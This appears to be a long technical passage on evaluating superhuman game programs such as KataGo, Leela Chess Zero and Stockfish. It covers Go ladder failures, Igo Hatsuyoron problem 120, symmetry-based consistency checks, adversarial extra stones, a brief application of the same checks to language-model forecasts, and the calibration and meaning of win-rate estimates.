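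Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) followed up AlphaGo Zero's trouble with ladders in *ELF OpenGo*, testing an open-source program that Facebook built with AlphaZero's methods. They collected 100 games with ladders from an online server for Go programs, took the decisive position from each, and added its rotations and reflections. The rate of mistakes rose and fell during training and never reached zero. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations a move generally reduced mistakes but did not eliminate them.

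Tian and colleagues suspect that the network's design makes it memorise particular ladders. The network consists of convolutional layers, which combine each point only with its neighbours. Information therefore needs many layers to cross the board, as KataGo's creator David Wu explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Wu says that adding components that summarise the whole board within a single layer made KataGo's network much stronger. The ELF OpenGo test doesn't isolate this cause, but an evaluator could do so by building the same ladder many times with the deciding stone at different distances. If the explanation is right, errors should become more common as the distance grows.

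An earlier version of ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players, using about 80,000 simulations a move. In some of those games its estimated chance of winning dropped suddenly, which Tian and colleagues attribute to weaknesses such as ladders. The professionals gained an advantage each time but could not keep it, so the weakness did not show in the results.

### Problem 120 of the Igo Hatsuyoron

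The *Igo Hatsuyoron* is a collection of 183 Go problems that Inoue Dosetsu Inseki, head of one of Japan's Go schools, compiled in 1713 for his best students. Many players consider number 120 the hardest Go problem ever composed. It fills the whole board, and an early choice can matter a hundred moves later. The problem centres on a *hanezeki*, a very rare formation in which a string of more than a dozen stones has only one liberty. The opponent could capture the string at once, but doing so at the wrong time loses a larger race in which each player tries to capture the other's stones first.

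In 2017, during an online question-and-answer session, someone asked AlphaGo's developers whether it could solve problem 120 or confirm an existing solution. David Silver replied that they had just asked Fan Hui, a strong player, who predicted that AlphaGo would solve it. Silver did not report a test result. He added that the more interesting question was whether AlphaGo would find the book answer or one that nobody had imagined. The questioner, one of a team of three amateurs studying the problem, answered that all the professionals' published solutions were wrong. Another participant suggested running AlphaGo Zero on the position.

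According to *Updates and a New Run*, a post about KataGo on the trading firm Jane Street's blog, earlier programs and KataGo's own June 2019 version almost completely failed to understand the problem. Wu calls a program with only normal training "basically hopeless" at it. Igo Hatsuyōron 120 (2019), a page on the amateurs' website, lists three obstacles. Neural networks handle large capturing races badly, the network has probably never seen such shapes, and it learns nothing while it searches. Because of the third obstacle, the network evaluates each variation with the same misconceptions, whereas a person who works out how the hanezeki behaves in one variation can use that knowledge in the next.

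Wu trained KataGo on the problem for a week with 28 graphics processors. About 70% of its self-play games began from the problem or from positions in variations that people had already explored, and the rest were ordinary games. The program received no information about which moves people thought best. Wu kept komi close to KataGo's estimate of a fair value at the time, so that a difference of a point or two could decide a game.

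KataGo learned how the hanezeki worked in the first day or two. For much of the week it preferred a line for Black that fails, until it found White's refutation. In the last few days it finally settled on a strange-looking move that the amateurs had already discovered. It also proposed new moves: the best human line had ended with Black winning by three points, but with KataGo's changes White won by one or two. The network's estimates were still far off in some lines, and in others it needed tens of thousands of simulations to settle on what seemed to be the right move.

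Volunteers continued the training. The amateurs' website, Igo Hatsuyôron 120, reports that by February 2022, after 11 months, KataGo's main line had 205 moves and ended with White ahead by one point. The line had not changed in the previous seven months, but the site calls the problem only "potentially" solved because a crucial move may still be missing. In January 2025 one of the researchers, posting as Cassandra in the forum thread *The most difficult problem ever. Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, wrote that other variations now looked like valid solutions too.

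Problem 120 exposed a weakness even though nobody has proved its answer. An evaluator can mark a program wrong for mishandling the hanezeki, because people can work out that part, but not for disagreeing about the final point. KataGo improved greatly after the week of training without a new design, so its training distribution explains much of the earlier failure.

### Whether such positions matter in play

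One objection to constructed positions is that they never occur in games, and some of them can't. Zahavy and colleagues include a version of the bishop fortress in which White has nine light-squared bishops. White still has three pawns, so at most five can have been promoted, which allows at most six light-squared bishops. An error in that position can't affect the result of a real game, although it may help explain an error in a more normal position.

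Other weaknesses do appear in games. Leela's fortress against Stockfish arose in a tournament, and the ladder positions came from games on a server. Opponents can also steer a game toward a weakness. In 2008 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top chess engine, by closing the position and offering sacrifices until it tried too hard to win. Zahavy and colleagues note that such successes have become rarer as engines have improved. But opponents trained to beat KataGo have done so by creating large circular groups, which are very rare in ordinary games. A hostile opponent may therefore be able to reach a position often even if it rarely occurs in normal play.

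An opponent still can't steer a game alone, because the program makes half the moves. To reach the Penrose position, for example, Black has to let its queen and both rooks get shut in. An evaluator can measure how hard the steering is by starting a few moves before the position that the program misplays. The program plays its usual side, against an opponent that knows which position to aim for. If the program enters the position again, the next test starts further back. A weakness that the program avoids from four moves away is much less serious than one it reaches from the opening. Wrong value estimates are especially dangerous here, because a program that evaluates the target position as a win for itself will play toward it.

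How much the objection matters also depends on what people use the program for. A tournament engine only needs to handle positions it can reach against some opponent. People who use an engine for analysis give it positions from other players' games and composed problems, including some that the engine would never have allowed in its own games. For them, problem 120 is a fair test as it stands.

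## Finding contradictions when the right answer is unknown

For most positions, an evaluator has neither a database of answers nor a proof like the one a fortress allows. The evaluator can still give the program two positions whose values must agree and compare its estimates. If a chess engine gives White an 80% chance of winning in one position and a 30% chance in an equivalent one, at least one estimate is wrong, and the evaluator can tell without knowing which side is better. Software engineers use this kind of consistency check, which they call metamorphic testing, on programs whose correct output is hard to work out.

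*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the general rule. Suppose that whenever inputs x₁, …, xₙ satisfy a relation P, the correct answers must satisfy a relation Q. If a person can verify that P holds and the program's answers violate Q, at least one of those answers is wrong. Passing these checks, however many times, does not prove that any answer is right.

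### Why the answers must agree

Most of the checks for board games use symmetry. Suppose a transformation T pairs every legal move in a position s with exactly one legal move in T(s), paired moves lead to paired positions, and paired finished games have the same result. Then s and T(s) have the same game-theoretic value. Paired positions have equal values at the end of the game by assumption. One move earlier, the player to move has the same set of values to choose from in both positions, so their values are equal too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier move back to s.

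In chess, every piece except the pawn moves the same way in all directions. A position without pawns or castling rights therefore keeps its value in all eight orientations of the board (four rotations and their mirror images). Pawns advance only towards the opponent, and left–right mirroring preserves that direction, so comparing a position with its left–right mirror image still works as a test when there are pawns, provided neither side has castling rights.

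The colours in any chess position can be swapped without changing the prospects of the player to move. To do this, the evaluator reflects the board from top to bottom, exchanges the colours of the pieces and the castling rights, and gives the move to the other side. In Go, all eight orientations of the board are equivalent, but a colour swap must also transfer the komi to Black.

Two more checks compare a position with the one that follows it. If a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the game-theoretic value, so the estimates before and after should match. They should also match if the program plays the best move. If the estimate falls after the program's recommended move, either an estimate is wrong or the move is a mistake. If it rises, at least one estimate must be wrong, because no move can improve the value for the player who makes it.

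Small departures from these conditions can invalidate a test. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, rotated 500 pawnless positions, but 223 of the originals had castling rights that the rotated versions lost. They kept only pairs that Stockfish evaluated almost equally, which limits the effect of this difference but makes the test depend on Stockfish's evaluations.

### How large the error must be

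In the examples that Fluri and colleagues published, rotating or mirroring the board changed Leela Chess Zero's estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points. Suppose the two estimates were 85% and 16%, and the correct figure for both positions is w. The errors, |0.85 − w| and |0.16 − w|, add up to at least 0.69 whatever w is, so the larger error is at least 34.5 percentage points. It equals 34.5 points only if w is 50.5%, midway between the two estimates.

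Under perfect play the position is either a win or not, so the correct win probability is either 100% or 0%. If it is a win, the estimate of 16% is wrong by 84 points, and if it isn't, the estimate of 85% is wrong by 85, so one of the two must be wrong by at least 84 points. In general, when the correct value must be 0% or 100%, at least one of two estimates is off by at least the full gap between them. If the estimates are instead forecasts of results between imperfect players, the correct value can be anything from 0% to 100%, and we can only conclude that one estimate is off by at least half the gap.

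Half the gap can also be the right bound on a scale that includes draws. If a program scores a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as 1, and rates two equivalent positions at 0.6 and −0.6, the true result could be a draw. Each estimate would then be wrong by 0.6, which is half the gap between them.

### Leela under four checks

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela on that scale, with 400 visits a position and settings that made its evaluations almost exactly repeatable. They took 400,000 middlegame positions from master games, all after move 15 and with at least ten pieces on the board. Pawnless positions with many pieces are rare in such games, so the researchers generated 200,000 at random, giving both sides the same four pieces. They evaluated each pawnless position in several orientations and recorded the largest difference between the evaluations.

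| Check | Above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | <0.01% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | <0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Colour swap | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

Large contradictions were rare, but the samples were big enough to contain many. At a rate of 0.09%, Leela's estimates differed by more than a quarter of the scale in about 180 of 200,000 positions. The rows can't be used to rank the checks fairly, because the rotation test used artificial positions and kept the largest of several differences.

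Leela's near-perfect result on the colour swap may reflect how its designers encoded the board more than its understanding of chess. Networks in this family receive the board from the perspective of the player to move, so a position and its colour-swapped version are almost identical as inputs.

Leela failed the recommended-move check on a position from a master-level game. It gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move to e8. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to 0%, because the move gave White a chance to checkmate. Leela's estimate for a position is defined as its estimate for the best move it has found there, so both numbers referred to the position after the rook move. The second search began one move later and presumably had enough visits left to find the mate. The contradiction revealed a blunder, which a person could confirm by playing out the mate.

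Contradictions became rarer with more search, but slowly. On the recommended-move check, 54% of positions had a difference above 0.05 with a single visit, 19.5% with 400 visits and 6.5% with 3,200. The eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 visits reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. Each doubling therefore removed roughly 30% to 47% of those remaining.

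A chess player objected online that Leela might not be superhuman with so few visits. The player's own copy had found the same clearly winning move in both positions of one published pair after about 12,000 visits, which took a few seconds. The researchers replied that an outside estimate had rated a 2021 version of Leela at about 3000 with 100 visits and 3300 with 1,000, above any human player. They added that Leela contributors thought newer versions were probably superhuman with only 20 visits. The player then accepted that hundreds of visits were almost certainly enough for superhuman play.

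That resolves the doubt about strength, except for single-visit play, which is weaker. But the 12,000-visit result suggests that at least some of these contradictions come from too little search, so they may never affect an engine that searches for minutes in a tournament.

### Searching for contradictions

Random sampling finds rare failures slowly, so Fluri and colleagues also searched for them with a genetic algorithm. They started with 1,000 random pawnless positions and scored each by how much Leela's estimate changed when they rotated the board 180 degrees. They selected the highest scorers, swapped pieces between pairs of them, made small random changes, and repeated this for up to 20 generations. They then restarted with new positions until they had examined 50,000.

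With Leela at 1,600 visits, random sampling found differences above 0.5 in 0.05% of positions, while three runs of the evolutionary search found them in 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.3%. The same runs found fewer differences above 0.05, in about 9% of positions compared with about 15% for random sampling. The evolutionary search is useful for collecting severe cases to study, but its rates describe the positions it was steered towards and don't measure how common the errors are in games.

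### Stockfish and the order of moves

The researchers also ran the four checks on Stockfish 15.1, once with its neural network and once with its older, handwritten evaluation. They adjusted the amount of search until each version scored about evenly against Leela at 400 visits. This took 81,000 positions per search for the network version and 4.1 million for the handwritten one. They then also tested the handwritten version at 81,000 positions per search. The table gives the share of positions with a difference above 0.5.

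| Check | Network, 81,000 | Handwritten, 4.1 million | Handwritten, 81,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 1.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Colour swap | 0.9% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Forced move | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Rotation and reflection | 1.8% | 0.4% | 6.9% |

At equal playing strength, Stockfish's handwritten evaluation was more consistent than its network, but most of that advantage came from its much larger search. When both used the same amount of search, the handwritten evaluation was about as inconsistent as the network or more so. Stockfish's inconsistency rates are not comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish reports a certain win as soon as a win is likely enough, while Leela does so only when it finds a forced mate. This makes the differences between Stockfish's estimates larger.

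In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues asked whether contradictions like these reveal faults worth fixing. An earlier test had found many in Stockfish, often in random positions, when it searched ten half-moves deep. They repeated that test and got the same results. They then used 21,000 positions from Lichess games and searched 20 half-moves deep. Contradictions under left–right mirroring became much rarer, and almost none remained once they ignored evaluation differences of less than about a third of a pawn.

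Contradictions can also come and go as the search deepens. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish at depth 20 put White 0.66 pawns ahead, but when the colours were swapped, it put Black 2.17 pawns ahead. The estimates agreed at depth 21, disagreed at 22 and 24, and agreed at every depth from 25 to 30. In a sample of 200 game positions, every contradiction eventually disappeared for good. An evaluator who tests at a single depth can therefore miss a contradiction or find one that a deeper search would remove.

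Martin and colleagues traced many of the contradictions to the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. Transforming the board changes that order, and the order affects which lines the engine searches. When they made the order match in both versions of a position, they removed over 95% of the differences in random positions and about 64% in Lichess positions at depth 10. At depth 20, the same change removed only 10% and 5%, respectively.

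They conclude that the behaviour is a feature of the search, not a bug. This is reasonable for Stockfish's developers, since a fixed order would slow the engine without making it stronger. But the contradictory numbers are still errors. At depth 20, in over 3% of random positions and 0.4% of Lichess positions, the engine found a forced mate in one version of the position and missed it in the other. In those pairs the evaluator knows which answer is right, although many of the positions were probably so one-sided that missing the mate would not have changed the result.

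### Stones that should not matter

Another check in Go is to add two stones that should leave the best move unchanged, without changing whose turn it is. One goes inside a player's own secure territory, where under Chinese rules it usually changes nothing, because it counts the same as the empty point it covers. The other goes deep inside the opponent's territory, where it is usually dead. This is only a rule of thumb, because an extra stone may take away a liberty or help a capture elsewhere.

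In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a strong program, KataGo with a large network and 800 simulations per position, to decide which added stones were meaningless. A stone counted as meaningless if adding it changed KataGo's estimate of the winning chance by no more than 0.1. The added stones counted as a success only if they made the tested program switch from a good move to one that lowered the estimated winning chance by at least 0.5. The good move also had to remain good after the stones were added, and the bad move had to be bad without them.

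The examiner could make the same mistake as the program under test, especially when both were KataGo. Lan and colleagues reduced this risk by making the examiner analyse the move that had been best in the original position. The result is still weaker evidence than one obtained by rotating a chess position, because it relies on another program's evaluation.

In one position from an AlphaGo Zero self-play game, Black could kill a group of white stones with a move on the bottom edge. KataGo found the move with 50 simulations. With one black and one white stone added to the board, KataGo instead saved four black stones and let the white group live, an error amateurs could recognise.

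The main test used 99 games and the networks of KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and CGI, without search. Adding at most two stones made the network choose a losing move in 92% to 97% of the games, depending on the program. The researchers also tested KataGo with search on 19 AlphaGo Zero games. They got it to choose a losing move in all 19 games when it used 25 simulations, and in 68% of them when it used 50.

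These figures give the share of games in which at least one altered position caused a mistake, so they are not error rates. An average game offered about 600,000 altered positions to try. The results show that almost every game has such a position, and that a search of 50 simulations often fails to correct the mistake. They do not establish what happens with the much larger searches used in serious play.

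People confirmed many of the errors. Three amateurs looked at 100 random examples and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 of them. They agreed on the other 10 after longer thought and discussion. Given the original move as a hint, they could also see that every bad move by a network without search was wrong. They could see this for only 70% of the bad moves by programs with search, because those mistakes were subtler.

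Some of the failures came from the record of recent moves rather than the stones themselves. These networks receive the latest moves as part of the input, and the added stones replaced those moves in the record. In the example with the white group, KataGo's network found the right move again when the input listed a nearby white move as the latest. When the researchers averaged the network's move probabilities over two orderings of the same game, the success rate against the network fell from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with up to two.

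Changing the order of moves would be a cleaner test than the extra stones. Apart from the rule against repeating a position, the value of a Go position depends only on the board and whose turn it is, so a position must have the same value whichever order of moves led to it. Checking whether a program follows this rule doesn't require anyone to know the correct value.

The study also found that a stronger program isn't always more consistent. KataGo wins more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero when both use 800 simulations, but it was harder to cause errors in Leela Zero's value estimates than in KataGo's. A much weaker player can also recognise a strong program's errors. In half of 20 games of NoGo, a variant of Go that forbids captures, the researchers found errors that a simpler program could confirm, even though it had lost all 1,000 of its games against the program that made them.

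Lan and colleagues had no method for steering a game into the positions they found, so their results prove errors of judgement but don't show that an opponent could exploit them.

### Errors that leave no contradiction

A program that evaluates every position as a draw passes all the symmetry checks and both move checks. An engine that rates a fortress as winning because of the extra material will probably also make the same mistake in the mirror image, where the material is unchanged. Consistency checks are good at finding errors that depend on orientation, colour, move order or search depth, but they often miss errors that the program makes everywhere.

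Averaging can remove a contradiction without correcting the error behind it. If a network gives a won position a 90% chance of winning in one orientation and 10% in another, a program that averages them will report 50% for both. The program now passes the consistency check, but both answers are 50 points too low. AlphaGo's search did something similar by rotating or reflecting positions at random before its networks evaluated them. Averaging can improve play, because errors in different directions partly cancel. An evaluator who wants to find the network's weaknesses should test the network alone, without such averaging.

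Search can hide contradictions in the same way. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained a program with AlphaZero's methods on tic-tac-toe until it played perfectly against a perfect opponent. They compared its value estimates with the true value of every legal position. The program confidently predicted a loss in some won positions, even where its policy network chose the winning move. The errors were largest in positions it had rarely or never visited in training, so contradictions may help identify positions that training covered poorly.

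Grupen and colleagues also measured the disagreement between policy and value with a single number. They gave each move a probability proportional to e^v, where v is the value, between −1 and 1, of the position after the move, and calculated how far the policy's probabilities differed from these. This number can be used to compare networks, but it doesn't prove an error in any one position. If one of five moves wins and the other four lose, correct values of 1 and −1 give the winning move a probability of only about 65%, so a policy that rightly gives it 100% would still be counted as disagreeing.

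A contradiction affects a game only if it can change a move. To check this, the evaluator can translate the program's recommended move in the transformed position back to the original position and compare it with the move recommended there. If the moves match, the contradiction may be harmless. If they differ, they could still be equally good, so the evaluator needs a much deeper search, or a proof, to find out whether one leads to a worse result. Comparing moves alone would miss many contradictions, since two very different estimates often lead to the same move.

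### Forecasts and language models

The same logic applies outside games, wherever the answers are not yet known. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for forecasts and checked them against each other. The probabilities that an event will and will not happen must add up to one, for example, but GPT-4's sum was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of cases. Instructing it to consider the opposite question reduced this to 2.9%, but large disagreements between its forecasts for differently worded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

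*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured contradictions by the profit they would guarantee to someone betting against the forecaster. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a bettor can sell it a bet on each party for 60 cents that pays a dollar if that party wins. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar. Across a range of models from 2024, more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate once the results were known, though the correlation was above 0.9 for some consistency checks and weak for others.

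A program may fail a consistency test for reasons other than poor judgment of the game. Hu and colleagues asked six language models from late 2025 to evaluate chess positions written in standard notation. At most 10.6% of the rotated pairs received scores within three pawns of each other. In 818 answers, a model rejected a rotated position by wrongly claiming that one side had more than one king. The models had misread the notation, so the test revealed little about how well they judge chess positions.

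Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked a model several related questions and adjusted the answers until they agreed. It improved on the consistency checks it was built to satisfy but not on the others, and its forecasts were no more accurate.

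## What the program's value estimates mean and how to check them

A program can pass every consistency check and still misjudge positions, so an evaluator also needs to test its estimates against outside evidence. To do that, the evaluator has to know what the estimates measure. When a Go program shows "Black 90%", it estimates how often Black would win if both players were like itself. This is different from the game-theoretic value and from Black's chance of beating a particular person.

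### What the network learns to predict

Programs of this kind learn from positions labelled with the final results of self-play games. As *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* explains, AlphaZero's method gives every position in a game the same result, so a blunder on move 200 can change the label of every earlier position. Training then adjusts the network to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how far its predictions are from the labels. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives KataGo's basic loss for one position:

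L = −1.5 · Σ z(r) log ẑ(r) − Σ π(m) log π̂(m) + c‖θ‖².

In the first sum, r is a win or a loss, z(r) is 1 for the result that occurred and 0 for the other, and ẑ(r) is the network's probability for that result. The second sum compares the network's move probabilities, π̂(m), with probabilities π(m) based on the visits in the search. The last term discourages large weights θ in the network.

The game-theoretic value appears nowhere in this formula. Suppose Black won a share q of the training games from positions that the network cannot tell apart. If the network gives Black a winning chance of p, its average loss on the result is proportional to

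−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = q. AlphaGo's squared-error loss has its minimum at the same place.

Now suppose Black is theoretically lost in these positions because White has a refutation, but the program finds it in only one self-play game in ten. Black wins the other nine, so q is 0.9. With natural logarithms, the average loss is 0.33 for an estimate of 90% and 4.15 for an estimate of 1%, even though 1% is much closer to the truth. Training therefore pushes the estimate towards 90%. The estimate will come down only if the program finds the refutation more often.

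The games also come from a weaker version of the program than the one that plays matches. In KataGo's main run for the 2020 paper, about three quarters of the moves used a quick search of 100 to 200 positions, and the rest used 600 to 1,000. In a match, the program may search far more positions, which can correct the network's estimate wherever the search goes deep enough to reveal what happens.

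### Evaluations in chess

In chess, a single number can also be the same for a safe position and a risky one. Lc0's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that AlphaZero and early versions of Leela counted a draw as half a win, so an estimate of 50% could mean a certain draw or a position that each side wins half the time. Leela's networks have given separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss since July 2019.

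To estimate the result between particular players, Leela has to adjust these probabilities. Lc0 (2023) describes a setting that uses both players' Elo ratings to make the forecast more or less decisive. But the search still runs at full strength, so the forecast still reflects combinations that neither player would find, and it can be badly wrong in the positions people find hardest.

Stockfish's "pawns" are now a kind of probability too. Under its *WDL model*, an advantage of 1.00 means that the engine has a 50% chance of winning from the position in self-play, at a set stage of the game and a set time limit. The developers update this scale as the engine changes. When they recalculated it from two million games in September 2026, a position that had shown 0.78 then showed about 1.00, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026). The change affected only the displayed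 values, and Stockfish played exactly as before. An evaluator comparing evaluations from two versions should therefore convert them to probabilities first.

### Biases of a winning percentage

A program that maximises its chance of winning gains nothing from a larger margin. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020) note in *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go* that most Go engines, once their estimated chance of winning reaches about 98%, start to play moves that lose points but keep the win. When AlphaGo played such moves, people at first thought they were mistakes. In an online game by a player whom Egri-Nagy and Törmänen suspected of using an engine, White played almost perfectly until the estimate reached 98% at move 86, then less precisely.

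Estimated winning chances also differ little between moves when the program is far behind. If one move gives a 0.5% chance of winning and another gives 0.4%, the difference may be smaller than the error in the estimates, even if the second move loses ten more points. The program's choice between them is then nearly arbitrary. KataGo's search reduces this problem, whether the program is far ahead or far behind, by maximising a blend of winning chances and score.

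A sudden fall in the winning chance can also point to the wrong move. In a game with a large handicap, Black's lead may shrink steadily for a hundred moves while the estimate stays above 90%, then collapses when the lead disappears, making the last small mistake look decisive although it was only one of many. Shin Jin-seo started his handicap games with an estimated winning chance of 99%, but such a figure is a poor guide to the size of a lead. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen give the example of a one-point mistake that lowers the winning chance by 5 percentage points early in the game but by 50 near the end.

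The estimates also depend on komi and rules. Programs such as ELF OpenGo and early Leela Zero cannot adjust to a different komi. KataGo takes the komi and some of the rules as inputs and trains on games in which they vary. Gao (2022), in *PGD*, reports that KataGo gives Black a 64% chance of winning with a komi of 4.5 and 39% with 7.5. A program that judged every game as if komi were 7.5 might therefore underrate Black's chances by about 25 percentage points in an older game with a komi of 4.5.

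### What score and ownership add

KataGo also predicts the final score and the *ownership* of each point on the board, meaning which player will control it at the end. Wu added these predictions to speed up learning. If the program loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership errors show where the mistake was, which the result alone can't do. Without these two predictions, a test version needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength.

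An evaluator can use KataGo's ownership map, which predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, to look for the cause of a wrong value estimate. Suppose KataGo gives Black a 90% chance of winning in a position that Black is losing. The map may predict that a surrounded black group will survive, and the evaluator can then test that group in other positions. If the map is right about every group, the error is probably elsewhere, such as in the count of small endgame gains.

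The predicted score can also be ambiguous, because a player can be ahead on average and still lose most games. In *Score mean versus probability*, a thread with Bill Spight, the Go player xela describes a position in which a player wins by 50 points if they can kill a large group and loses by 2 if they can't. If the attack works one time in ten, the player leads by 3.2 points on average but loses nine games out of ten. Spight prefers the median score for this reason.

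David Wu, who posts as lightvector, discussed a related problem in the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?* (spook, Spight and lightvector). Suppose a program is behind and can choose between a simple move that is sure to lose by 4 points and a complicated one that occasionally wins but loses by 20 on average. The program chooses the complicated move, so its average score in self-play is −20, although 4 extra points would make the game even. By KataGo's old score estimate, passing on the first move lost 20 points, but the loss was only about 14 by KataGo's own estimate of fair komi.

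Wu decided to train KataGo to predict how many points would make the position fair, and to show users that figure instead of the old measure. Later in the thread, he added that the old measure had underestimated differences in his latest test run, after overestimating them before. Evaluators who compare old and new versions of KataGo need to check that both show the same kind of score.

### Calibration against finished games

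A program is well calibrated if positions it rates at 70% lead to wins about 70% of the time. To test this, the evaluator collects positions with known results, groups them by the program's estimate, and compares the average estimate in each group with the share of wins.

Suppose an evaluator suspects that a program overrates large central frameworks. They take 1,000 positions in which Black has one, each from a different self-play game, and record the network's estimate for Black. The results might look like this:

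| Estimate for Black | Positions | Average estimate | Black's wins | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 280 | 4% | 12 | 4.3% |
| 10–40% | 150 | 25% | 39 | 26.0% |
| 40–60% | 110 | 50% | 54 | 49.1% |
| 60–90% | 180 | 77% | 118 | 65.6% |
| 90–100% | 280 | 97% | 262 | 93.6% |

The estimates are accurate when Black is behind or level but too high when Black is ahead. In the 60–90% group, sampling error is about 3 percentage points, so the 11-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In the top group, the gap is only 3.4 points, but Black lost 18 games, compared with about 8 expected from the estimates. The evaluator should repeat the test on positions without frameworks, because the program may overestimate Black's chances whenever Black is ahead, with or without a framework.

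Positions from the same game share a result, so taking 200 from each game would make the sample look much larger than it is. The groups of estimates also need to be chosen carefully, because estimates cluster near 0% and 100%. In a set of 3,748 positions from reviewed games, *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) found that about 56% of KataGo's estimates were below 10% or above 90%. An average over all positions would hide large errors among the estimates in between.

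The choice of finished games determines what the test measures. Gao's dataset of professional games allows a comparison with results between people:

| Komi | Games | KataGo's estimate for Black | Black's actual wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1,123 | 64% | 55.5% |
| 5.5 | 21,980 | 56% | 53.2% |
| 6.5 | 46,952 | 48% | 50.4% |
| 7.5 | 26,819 | 39% | 46.9% |
| 8 | 1,169 | 39% | 48.9% |

At a komi of 7.5, the gap is almost 8 percentage points, and sampling error is only about 0.3. KataGo's percentage is therefore a poor forecast of a game between professionals, but this doesn't show that KataGo misjudges the opening. In every row, the human result is closer to 50% than KataGo's estimate, as we would expect if people make larger mistakes, so that a small early advantage affects the result less. To check whether the percentage predicts KataGo's own games, the evaluator would need KataGo's self-play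 results.

More seriously, self-play results can hide an error in the estimate if the program also misplays the position. Suppose Black's position is theoretically lost, but the program, playing White, misses the refutation nine times in ten. Black then wins 90% of the self-play games, so an estimate of 90% is perfectly calibrated and the table shows no error. To expose the error, a different player has to finish the game, ideally an exact solver or someone who knows the refutation.

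### Comparing the network with a deeper search

When nobody can supply the right result, the evaluator can at least check whether more search changes the program's answer. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen measure this gap in two ways. The *hit rate* is the share of positions in which the search chooses the network's first choice. The other measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, uses the whole distribution:

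D = Σ p(m) ln(p(m) / π(m)),

where p(m) is the network's probability for move m and π(m) is the share of the search's visits that it received. They count only the moves that the search visited. If the network gives two moves 50% each and the search gives them 90% and 10%, D is about 0.51. If the network gives them 99% and 1% and the search reverses the figures, D is about 4.5.

The hit rate, measured over four complete games including AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, was 58% for an early, smaller KataGo network, which agreed with its own search in 550 of 956 positions. A later, larger network agreed in 588 (62%). The networks' divergence was also compared on one random position from each of 915 strong amateur games, with 100,000 visits per position. The stronger network had a smaller divergence on average, but its largest values were more extreme. The few positions with those values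 are good places to look for errors, because the search found something there that even the stronger network had missed.

A small gap between the network's estimate and the search's is weaker evidence. KataGo's loss trains the network to imitate the search, so the gap tends to shrink whether or not the search is right. Agreement between the network's own outputs is weaker evidence too. *Belief-Guided Decision Making with Uncertainty Gating in the Game of Go* (2026) treats a match between a program's preferred moves and its estimated value as a sign of coherent reasoning, but a program could be coherent in this way and still be wrong about which groups are alive.

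The search also depends on the network it is supposed to check. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how AlphaGo Zero's search uses the same model for itself and its opponent. If the network gives the opponent's refutation a very low probability and misjudges the resulting position, a larger search may just collect more estimates with the same error. Deeper search works best when the extra moves settle the question, for instance by capturing the disputed group. It isn't a reliable substitute for an exact answer, as KataGo's falling success rate in Husna and Müller's endgame problems showed.

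KataGo's network also predicts how much the search's estimate will vary at several search sizes. An evaluator could look for positions where the network predicts little variation but a deeper search changes the estimate a lot. In those positions, both the original estimate and the predicted variation are wrong, so a user would have no warning of the error.

### Other programs as judges

If two programs disagree strongly about who is winning, at least one is wrong about the game-theoretic value. A small disagreement may not be an error, since estimates of 60% and 70% could each be accurate for the program that produced it. The evaluator can play out the positions where the programs disagree most, or look for a proof of who wins them.

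Agreement between two programs is much harder to interpret than disagreement. Suppose each program misjudges 1% of some class of positions. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 0.01% of positions. But if the second program misjudges 80% of the positions that the first gets wrong, both will be wrong in 0.8% of positions, 80 times as many. Checking against the second program would reveal only a fifth of the first one's errors.

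Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, used KataGo's ownership map to study professional games and checked it against Leela Zero. Leela Zero has no ownership output, so they had it finish the game from each of 50 positions 200 times and averaged the results. The correlation between the two programs' maps was mostly between 0.70 and 0.98. They conclude that the maps reflect the position and not a quirk of KataGo's network. That conclusion is reasonable for the broad outlines of territory, but the comparison is much weaker evidence about rare errors, because 50 positions may contain none and because both programs learned by similar self-play.

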